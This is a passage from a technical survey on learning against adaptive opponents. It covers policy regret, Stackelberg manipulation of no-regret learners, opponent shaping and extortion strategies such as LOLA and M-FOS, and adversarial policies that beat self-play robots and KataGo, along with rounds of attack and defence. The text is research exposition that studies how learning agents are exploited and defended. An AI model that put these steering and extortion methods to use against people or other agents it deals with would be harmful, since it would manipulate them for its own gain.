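In words, the opponent's reply in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. If the learner uses deterministic policies and m = 1, it now needs to learn only one reply distribution for each combination of step, state and own action. In the example above, that is 200 distributions instead of replies to 2<sup>100</sup> policies.

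For m = 1, their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. For each step, state and learner action, collect the opponent's observed moves and keep every reply distribution that fits them almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. Estimate the value of each policy, assuming the most favourable of these distributions and adding a bonus for combinations of moves that the learner has rarely tried.
3. Play the policy with the highest estimate for one episode and add the results to the data.

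If the estimate was right, the policy earns a high reward. If it was too high, the new data correct it. With B actions for the opponent and H steps, the policy regret is at most about

$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2B\,T}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For a game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions per player, this is about 400,000 + 2,828√T. A learner can't lose more than 10 points an episode, so the bound becomes useful only after about 150,000 episodes, but that is tiny compared with 10<sup>30</sup>.

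The result depends heavily on this assumption. When a consistent opponent has m = 1, its replies to a given action in a given state and step always follow the same distribution, so the chances of reaching each next state are also fixed. With deterministic policies, the learner therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement learning could handle without modelling the opponent.

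When the opponent has a longer memory, it still reacts partly to the old policy for m − 1 episodes after each change, as tit-for-tat did in round 11. Tit-for-tat has m = 2 and is consistent, apart from its fixed opening move. A second algorithm therefore plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes without using the results, then keeps playing it for a long stretch and learns from that. It chooses policies that reach as many parts of the game as possible, and after each round of exploration it discards policies that look clearly worse than the best one.

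The regret still grows as √T, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/√d\*, where d\* is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy reaches any combination of state and action at a given step. If d\* is one in 10,000, this multiplies the main term by 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this factor is avoidable. The learner also needs to know an upper limit on m. The bounds are in terms of episodes and don't cover computing time, which can be large because, as they acknowledge, choosing the most promising policy can require searching the whole exponentially large set.

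### Whether a best responder is consistent

A best responder can change its reply abruptly. In rock-paper-scissors, it always plays paper if the learner slightly favours rock, but always plays scissors if the learner slightly favours paper. This jump does not violate consistency, because the definition compares only policies that are identical in the state concerned. Restricting the learner to deterministic policies would be a mistake in this game. All three lose every round to a best responder, so the learner could have zero policy regret within that class even though it always lost.

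In games with several steps, a best responder can violate the definition itself. Suppose the opponent first chooses one of two rooms. In the right room, the learner always loses half a point. In the left room, it loses one point with probability p, which depends on its policy there. A best responder chooses the left room if p = 0.51 and the right room if p = 0.49. A small change in the learner's policy at the second step therefore reverses the opponent's choice at the first step, even though the learner's policy at the first step has not changed.

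Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents and that optimal play requires it. This holds for opponents that care only about immediate rewards, or in games where the opponent's moves don't affect later states, but the example shows that it isn't true in general. Their results also allow slightly inconsistent opponents, with a penalty that grows in proportion to T, but only if the ratio between the two reply probabilities stays bounded. In the example, the probability of choosing the left room falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is unbounded.

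In a zero-sum game, the most a fixed policy can earn against a best responder is the value of the game, so a learner that approaches this value has low policy regret even though the opponent is not consistent. In a general-sum game, the target is the Stackelberg value, which a player can secure by committing first. A worst-case guarantee can fall well short of that target.

### What the learner needs to see

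External regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Standard methods can keep it low against any opponent in one-shot games such as rock-paper-scissors, but in games with several steps, whether a learner can do so depends heavily on what it can observe.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider a learner that sees the state and its own reward but not the opponent's moves. They prove that learning can be hard using a game that works like a combination lock with a secret code of H bits. At each of H steps, the learner is in one of two states and chooses between two actions, and that step's bit of the code determines which action is correct in each state. The opponent randomises which state comes next, so the learner can't tell whether its last action was correct. Only a complete sequence of correct actions leads to the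 high reward. The learner must guess among 2<sup>H</sup> codes, so its external regret grows linearly until it has played on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> episodes.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove similar exponential bounds even for a learner that sees all of the opponent's moves. The bounds hold even if the opponent only picks at random from H policies that depend on the current state, or follows a single fixed policy that depends on the history of the episode. In the second case, the opponent can use that history to imitate a hidden state.

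The learner can do better if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. The learner can then estimate how every policy it could have played would have done against the opponent, and give more weight to those with the best totals so far. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that this keeps external regret to order √T when the policies being compared depend only on the current state and step. The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, which is about 69 for 2<sup>100</sup> policies.

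Revealing the opponent's policy doesn't help with policy regret in general. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that the opponent's reply to one policy may give no information about its reply to another, so the bound based on one secret policy still applies.

Even when the opponent's policies are revealed, external regret can remain high if the learner is compared with policies that can use the full history. Suppose the opponent chooses a random sequence of heads and tails in each episode, and the learner earns a point for matching the last toss. No learner can expect to match it more than half the time. But unless there are exponentially many episodes, one can construct a policy in hindsight that uses the earlier tosses to identify most of the sequences and match their last toss. Regret is high here because the learner is compared with a policy that no learner could have found in time.

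Computation is a further obstacle. Liu, Wang and Jin show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low external regret in general. This holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent chooses from a small known set of policies and reveals its choice after every episode.

Tian and colleagues therefore compare the learner's results with the equilibrium value of the game. If the learner cannot see the opponent's moves, their algorithm falls short of this value by a total of order T<sup>2/3</sup> over T episodes, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. A related algorithm that uses the opponent's moves reduces this to order √T. Ignoring other factors, reducing the average shortfall to 0.01 takes a million episodes in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

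This guarantee protects the learner from exploitation but does not require it to exploit its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can secure 1 point a round by defecting, so constant defection against tit-for-tat satisfies the guarantee.

### Smooth replies and fading memory

Two papers from June 2026 extend this work to opponents with other limits on how they react. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, allows each player to see only part of the state, provided that the learner's observations over a few steps reveal enough about the hidden part. The opponent's action probabilities may change by at most L times the change in the learner's action probabilities, as the opponent estimates them from what it has seen. This smoothness condition excludes an opponent that always plays a best response, even in rock-paper-scissors,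 because an arbitrarily small change in the learner's probabilities can change the best response. An opponent that chooses better replies more often, but never switches abruptly, can satisfy the condition.

The condition doesn't cover opponents that plan ahead, however smooth they are. In the two-room game, the learner's action probabilities at the first step stay the same, so the condition would require the opponent's choice of room to stay the same as well.

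Arora's algorithm plays one policy at a time for increasingly long periods, and stops early if the results contradict the model that made the policy look promising. Without this test, it could play a bad policy for a large share of the episodes. The policy regret grows as √T, and no method can improve on this rate. The proof of that limit uses an opponent that makes the same move every time, so ordinary trial and error alone leads to regret that grows as √T. If an opponent's replies are smooth enough, the fact that it reacts doesn't change the rate, although it can make the other factors in the bound much larger.

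The opponent may also remember every past policy, as long as older ones count for less. Suppose each policy has 90% of the weight of the one after it. In a run of a million episodes, Arora's algorithm would then play each new policy for about 145 episodes before using the results. As in the earlier work, the bounds don't make the computation practical, because planning with hidden information is very hard even when the learner knows all the rules.

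Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues study repeated games in which players react to the moves they have seen, not to each other's policies. Their measure, repeated policy regret, can compare the learner with strategies that also react to past moves, such as tit-for-tat, as well as with strategies that always play the same move. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that limiting players' memory to the last few rounds isn't enough to make low regret achievable, because a player's own moves can carry older information forward. For example, a player using grim trigger needs to remember only the last round, cooperating if both players cooperated and defecting otherwise, yet after a single defection that player defects in every later round.

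They therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade. If two histories share their last k rounds, the opponent's probability of making any given move after one history must be at least 1 − γ<sup>k+1</sup> times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. This excludes exact tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. A noisy version that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection satisfies the condition with γ = 8/9.

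One of their algorithms, which limits a simpler form of this regret, requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. A move with a probability of 50% after one history must have a probability of at least 43.75% after every other, so the opponent can barely react. Another algorithm can handle the noisy version of tit-for-tat, because it requires only a limited memory, a minimum probability for every move and strategies that change slowly. However, if the total change in those strategies is fixed, the number of rounds in its guarantee grows as 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, where ε is the average regret, so reducing the regret to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds.

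## Predicting and steering an opponent that learns

An opponent that runs a learning algorithm updates its policy using the results of past games, so the other player's moves are also its training data. A player who knows this can choose some moves to influence what the opponent learns, even if those moves bring little immediate reward. How much the player can gain this way depends on how the opponent learns.

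### The Stackelberg value

Suppose a leader and a learner play the following game many times, and the leader will try to steer the learner. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the leader one point more than Down whatever the learner does. In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader therefore plays Up, the learner replies with Left, and each earns 1. If the leader could commit to Down first, the learner's best reply would be Right and the leader would earn 2. The leader could do better by committing to play Up and Down half the time each. Left and Right would then both earn the learner an average of 0.5, and if it chose Right, the leader would average 2.5.

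The leader's Stackelberg value is 2.5. This is the most it can earn by committing to a policy, which may be random, when the learner best-responds to it. The definition assumes the learner breaks ties in the leader's favour. In practice, the leader can play Down slightly more than half the time, which makes Right strictly better for the learner and still earns the leader almost 2.5.

The leader doesn't have to announce its policy, because a learner can discover it from play. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low external regret. The leader plays nearly the same mixture in every round, and the learner must end up choosing the best reply almost all the time. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that a mixture of its other actions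 could always match or beat.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also show that a leader who changes its behaviour partway through can sometimes earn more. This is their example, with the small payoff in the first cell set to 0.1:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. The leader gains points only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the leader loses two points a round. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives it more than 0 on average.

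Now suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the leader plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner in total:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 551 | −1 | −449 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right |

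The leader earns nothing in the first half and about 900 points in the second, or 0.9 a round over the whole game. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but Mid's record from the first half is so bad that it takes 500 rounds to recover. The learner ends with about 0 points, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is about zero.

A learner this predictable would have high regret against some opponents. But Deng and colleagues prove that the leader's strategy works against all mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. These include several standard algorithms with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its past payoff.

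The leader can treat a mean-based learner's running totals as the state of a planning problem, where each of the leader's moves shifts the totals in a known direction. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan. Finding the Stackelberg value is easier. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that it can be computed in polynomial time for a known payoff table.

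### Why low swap regret prevents this

External regret compares the learner with a single fixed action. Swap regret compares it with every rule φ that replaces each of its actions with a particular alternative:

$$SR(T)=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\phi(b_t),a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here b<sub>t</sub> is the learner's action in round t, a<sub>t</sub> is the leader's, and u is the learner's payoff. In the example, the learner played Right in about 450 rounds, all while the leader was playing Bottom. Playing Mid instead in those rounds would have earned it about 450 more points, so its swap regret is about 450, although its external regret is zero.

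Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the leader's moves within each group form some mixture, and low swap regret means that the learner's action is close to a best reply to that mixture. The leader therefore earns hardly more in that group than it would by committing to the mixture, and committing to any mixture earns at most the Stackelberg value.

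Low external regret is enough to limit a leader's gains in two cases. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium value, and no leader can push a learner with low external regret below the learner's equilibrium value. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so no leader can average more than 2.5 in the first game.

A developer can build a learner with low swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary algorithm for each action. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how this defeats the leader in the example. When the learner switches to Right, the copy responsible for Right starts with a fresh record, which soon shows that Mid would earn more. The learner moves to Mid, and the leader loses two points a round. However, this method learns more slowly. With k actions, the guarantees Hartline gives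 require about k times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) reports that low swap regret is also, in a precise sense, necessary for this protection, but finds no direct equivalent when players have limited budgets. Hartline adds that games with several steps or private information require stronger conditions.

When there are several learners, an opponent may be able to manipulate them even if each has low swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms compete on a platform. The platform's owner may be able to profit by changing its behaviour over time to steer them. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium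 in every round. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method can combine joint protection with low external regret in all games.

### How slowly the protection can arrive

Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish. For a learner with average swap regret r, the leader's average payoff is at most

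$$SV+C\,r$$

where SV is the Stackelberg value and C is a constant that depends on the game. The bound approaches SV as r shrinks, but C can be as large as one likes. Hartline's example, with one payoff set to 0.01, is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right becomes the best reply if the leader ever plays Up. Suppose the leader plays Up in every round against a learner that uses multiplicative weights with the step size from Hartline's guarantee for payoffs of up to one point. A calculation shows that the learner still plays Left 40% of the time over 10,000 rounds, so the leader earns 0.40 a round. Over a million rounds, the leader still earns 0.08 a round.

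In the shorter run, the learner's regret is only 0.004 a round, but C is 100 in this game. Because the mistake reduces the learner's payoff so little, the learner corrects it slowly. A learner designed around the fact that it could gain at most 0.01 a round could take larger steps, and would then limit the leader to less than 0.01 a round over the same 10,000 rounds.

A leader may have to discover by playing which policy to commit to. Low swap regret in the learner can also speed this up, which may suit both players. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the leader can come close to its Stackelberg value within a polynomial number of rounds against any learner with low swap regret, but this takes exponentially long against some mean-based learners.

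The learner can also commit to a learning algorithm and let the opponent best-respond to it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows only a list of possible opponents and how likely each one is. The paper gives an efficient way to compute the best algorithm for this learner among those with low external regret. In effect, this algorithm offers each type of opponent a particular pattern of play and switches to a method with low swap regret if the opponent departs from it. In some games, standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights are never the best choice.

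### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

These results concern games small enough to write out as a table. For policies with many parameters, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, which takes the opponent's next update into account. Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the two players' parameters, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> their expected returns. A naive learner raises V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>) as if θ<sub>2</sub> were fixed. LOLA instead raises

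$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where Δθ<sub>2</sub> is the step that a naive opponent with step size η would take next. This step depends on θ<sub>1</sub>, so the first player can influence it. For small steps, the update with step size δ is

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Big]$$

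The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second combines how much θ<sub>1</sub> affects the direction in which the opponent moves and how much a change in the opponent's parameters would help the first player.

In the earlier number game, where one player wants xy small and the other wants it large, the extra term is the same pull toward 0 that stopped the players from circling, with strength α = η. Here the pull comes from anticipating the opponent's reply, so the designer doesn't need to choose a reference point.

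Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one player defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers a player's own score for the round by one point and raises the other player's by two. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

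Suppose a player cooperates with probability *a* after its opponent cooperates and *b* after its opponent defects. By cooperating, the opponent loses one point now and gains an average of 2(*a* − *b*) points in the next round, so cooperating raises its total score in a long game only if *a* − *b* is greater than 1/2. Two randomly initialised policies rarely have gaps this large, and naive learners drift toward defection. LOLA's extra term favours widening the gap, because this makes the opponent's next update more cooperative. The widest possible gap, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, gives tit-for-tat.

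Each row of the table shows the results of 50 training runs. The last column is for repeated matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is to play each side half the time.

| Both players use | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average reward in the prisoner's dilemma | Probability of playing the equilibrium in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
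| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive learning, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

Using LOLA also helps against a naive learner. In a separate comparison, LOLA earned −1.28 a round while the naive learner earned −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, so both players did better when one switched to LOLA. Two LOLA players did best, at −1.04 each. A second-order version, which expects its opponent to use LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA player, less than LOLA itself did. However, Foerster and colleagues warned that a method that searches more widely than gradient methods might still exploit LOLA.

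LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule. It did worse when Foerster and colleagues replaced the true parameters with estimates from the opponent's moves. They tested this in the original Coin Game, where a player earns one point for taking any coin but makes the other player lose two points by taking a coin of that player's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA players picked up were their own colour when they used the true parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates.

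When two LOLA players meet, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each player acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also move players away from a stable fixed point where naive learners would stay.

### Treating many updates as one long episode

LOLA looks only one update ahead, whereas steering can take hundreds of rounds, as in the three-column game. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid this limit with a method called M-FOS. They treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game:

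1. The state is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode, or a record of recent play.
2. The action is the policy that the M-FOS player will use in the next episode.
3. The reward is the return from that episode.
4. The opponent then updates its policy by whatever method it uses, which produces the next state.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the long game lasts for 100 opponent updates. M-FOS maximises the total return over all of them with an ordinary method such as PPO or a genetic algorithm, so an episode that earns little can still be worthwhile if it improves later ones. M-FOS doesn't require a formula for the opponent's learning rule, because it learns from the rule's effects during training. But it has to play through the opponent's learning many times, which is possible only if the developer can restart the opponent or has a good substitute. In the smallest games,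 M-FOS also receives the opponent's current policy as input.

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. The naive learner could have secured at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS had learned extortion, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One extortionate policy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and always defects after the opponent defects. An opponent that always cooperates gets −1.57 a round, which is better than the −2 it would get by always defecting. The extortioner gets −0.71, more than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

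A greedier extortioner could lower the 5/7 to just above a half, and the opponent would still do best to cooperate. The extortioner's payoff would then approach −0.5, its Stackelberg value in a long repeated game. M-FOS came very close to this payoff. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues had suspected a broader search might do.

Two M-FOS players can train together without either needing to model the other's model of it, but the outcome depends heavily on their starting policies. Lu and colleagues therefore first train against naive learners, then gradually replace these with another M-FOS player. The two players learned to cooperate when trained this way.

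Later work changed what the shaping player acts on. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which works with PPO and more than two players. It adds a term to the training signal that favours actions that help the other players when the game has so far gone better than expected, and actions that hurt them when it has gone worse. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method for influencing the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. This method improved behaviour in some controlled games, but its results in richer games with hidden roles were sensitive to the quality of the value estimates and the scale of the gradients.

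### Cooperation through in-context inference

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) explains how extortion can lead to cooperation. Learning-aware players, which anticipate how their opponents learn, first learn to extort naive learners. When two learning-aware players then meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. Cooperation emerged in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players, but not in a group of learning-aware players alone. Games against naive learners seem necessary because they reward a player for moving away from constant defection.

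In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked whether steering an opponent that learns requires separate kinds of player. A network that adapts within an episode might replace the naive learner, while ordinary training between episodes teaches the same network to influence others.

The experiment used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with two points added to each of Foerster and colleagues' payoffs. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player −1. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the moves.

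Weis and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode so far from round to round, in two ways. The first was a standard policy gradient method called A2C. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. PPI then uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and makes actions with better predicted results more likely:

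$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,\hat{Q}(x,a)\big)$$

Here x is the history of the episode, p is the network's prediction of its own next action, Q̂ is the simulated return, and β sets how strongly that return counts. After each batch of games, the network trains again on all the data collected so far.

Over ten random seeds, both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

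- **Telling agents who their opponent is:** At the start of each episode, the agent received the fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that it faced another learning agent. The learning agents ended in mutual defection.
- **Removing the fixed strategies:** The agents trained only against another learning agent. They again ended in mutual defection.

The first result is more informative because the agents still met the same varied opponents. An agent that knows it faces another learner can use a separate policy for those games, and has less reason to infer anything from its opponent's moves. The second comparison is harder to interpret for PPI because Weis and colleagues also changed how its network starts learning. It normally starts with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, which they replaced with random sequences of moves.

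They also tested each link in the proposed chain:

1. **Varied opponents produce in-context best responses.** Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, then tested it against particular ones. It moved to the best response within the episode.
2. **In-context best responses invite extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms. With PPI, it earned about 0.9 a round, and with A2C about 1.25.
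3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** They took two extortionate agents and trained them against each other. With PPI, both became more cooperative, within episodes and from one episode to the next.

The 5/7 policy shows why the second link holds. An agent that correctly identifies this policy will cooperate in every round, because that is the best response, and will earn 0.43 a round while the extortioner earns 1.29. The frozen agent is vulnerable because it responds well to fixed strategies and treats the extortioner as one.

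The third link is weaker with A2C. In five runs, pairs of extortionate agents at first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute the reversals to unstable training. The A2C extortioner also behaved irregularly in the second test, so its higher score may reflect a strategy specific to one frozen network.

These tests show that each step can happen separately, but in the full experiment all of them would have to happen at once in the same network. Partway through that training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and then cooperated more, which fits the explanation. They also mostly defected once they had identified an opponent as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

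### The cost of being adaptable

The result comes from one two-action game and networks with only 128 hidden units. Cooperation is also easy to recognise in this game because each player sees the other's last move exactly. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in large language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied data, but they did not test any. Whether it would work depends on how well such models infer an opponent's behaviour from its moves.

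It is also unclear how well the final agents would withstand a new exploiter. Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the frozen agent from the first step, but not against the cooperative agents from the full experiment. Those agents still need to adapt to fixed strategies in half their games, and extortion exploits that ability. An agent that always defects is safe from extortion but gives up the gains from cooperation.

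In a zero-sum game, mutual extortion cannot lead to cooperation. Low external regret would protect an adaptive agent in such a game, but training against fixed strategies does not guarantee low regret. In rock-paper-scissors, this training teaches an agent to beat its opponent's most frequent move. An opponent that knows this can predict the agent's next move and win nearly every round.

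## Whether a defence holds against the next attacker: robots and Go

Testing an adversarially trained agent against the old attacker shows only whether it has learned to counter that attacker. A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new attacker against it, as Pinto and colleagues did with their robots. Anyone with a copy of a deployed program could do the same. If the new attacker loses, the agent may be safe, or the attacker may have trained too briefly or from a bad starting point.

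### Robots that lose to odd movements

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes attacks on simulated humanoid robots that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play. The robots played three zero-sum games: a penalty shootout, a contest between a runner and a blocker, and sumo wrestling. In each game, Gleave's team held one robot's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against this victim with PPO, rewarding it for winning. The new opponents reliably beat most of the victims after training for less than 3% as many timesteps.

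In the penalty and running games, the attackers won without standing up or touching the victim. They flailed on the ground in ways that led the victim to move badly. In sumo, where a player who falls loses at once, the attacker instead knelt in the middle of the ring.

To find out why the attacks worked, the team fed some victims a false, constant reading of the opponent's position. These "masked" victims did worse against normal opponents but far better against the attackers, so the attackers had won by influencing what the victims saw, not by physical force. Which victim was better depended on the opponent. Gleave suggests that self-play left the robots vulnerable because it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

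The team then retrained the victims for 20 million timesteps, the same length of training the attackers had. Half the episodes were against the attacker and half against a normal opponent. The retrained victims resisted that attacker and did only slightly worse against normal opponents. But when the team repeated the attack, it found a new attacker that won by tripping the victim. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained robots were meaningfully more robust, since flailing on the ground was no longer enough to beat them.

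### Training against many attackers at once

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that such victims had faced too few kinds of attacker. They trained an agent against a population of opponents with the same design and goal but different random starting weights. The agent and its opponents took turns training.

One of the two test games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to get ahead of agents trained by plain self-play for 25 million timesteps, and almost twice as many to get ahead of agents trained with 80 opponents. But every opponent trained for as long as the agent, so the defence took about 80 times as much computation as self-play.

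Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too. Their average results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million timesteps, although some of these agents were much harder to attack than others. In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out. Training with a population clearly helped there, but training with 16 opponents helped no more than training with two, perhaps because different starting weights don't produce very different opponents.

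### How a weak player beat KataGo

The robots played their games worse than people would, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, was a better test. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

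Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo's strongest network from 2022. The attacker followed the ordinary rules of play. It could ask the victim's network what it would do in any position, but could not see its weights. Training differed from self-play in three ways:

- The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
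- When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, and then to more search, as its win rate rose.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new attacker, which exploited a different weakness. When a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed ring, KataGo does not notice that the group is in danger until it is too late to save it.

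This "cyclic" attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits. The attacker also won some games against other Go programs it had never trained against, and human experts could learn to carry out the attack.

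Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. Earlier research had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, but this cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world.

### Training on chosen positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%, but when Tseng and colleagues retuned that attacker against the defended network, its win rate rose back to 92%. The whole attack used 8% as much compute as the defence.

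The win rate depends on how much KataGo searches. The table covers a year of the contest, beginning with a test by Wang and colleagues.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retuned again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
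| May 2024 | Another retuned cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and KataGo later loses the game as a result. The attack does not rely on a ring, so fixing KataGo's weakness against rings would not have stopped it. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker from an early version of the original one, which had not yet settled on the cyclic strategy, to encourage it to find a different one. It did much worse when KataGo searched more, but 512 visits is well above the 64 that they estimate this network needs to be superhuman.

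In February 2024 the developer added positions from both December attackers to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But another retuned attacker then won 75% of its games.

The 8% figure can mislead because it compares the attack with all of KataGo's training, nearly all of which was ordinary self-play. The last retuning took 293 GPU-days (days of work on one Nvidia V100 graphics chip), only 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days behind the May 2024 network. But the chosen positions also took little compute. If they made up a few tenths of a percent of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days of training since the defence began, they took less than 100 GPU-days. The defender could patch a known attack with less compute than a new attack required, but had to wait for each new attack to appear.

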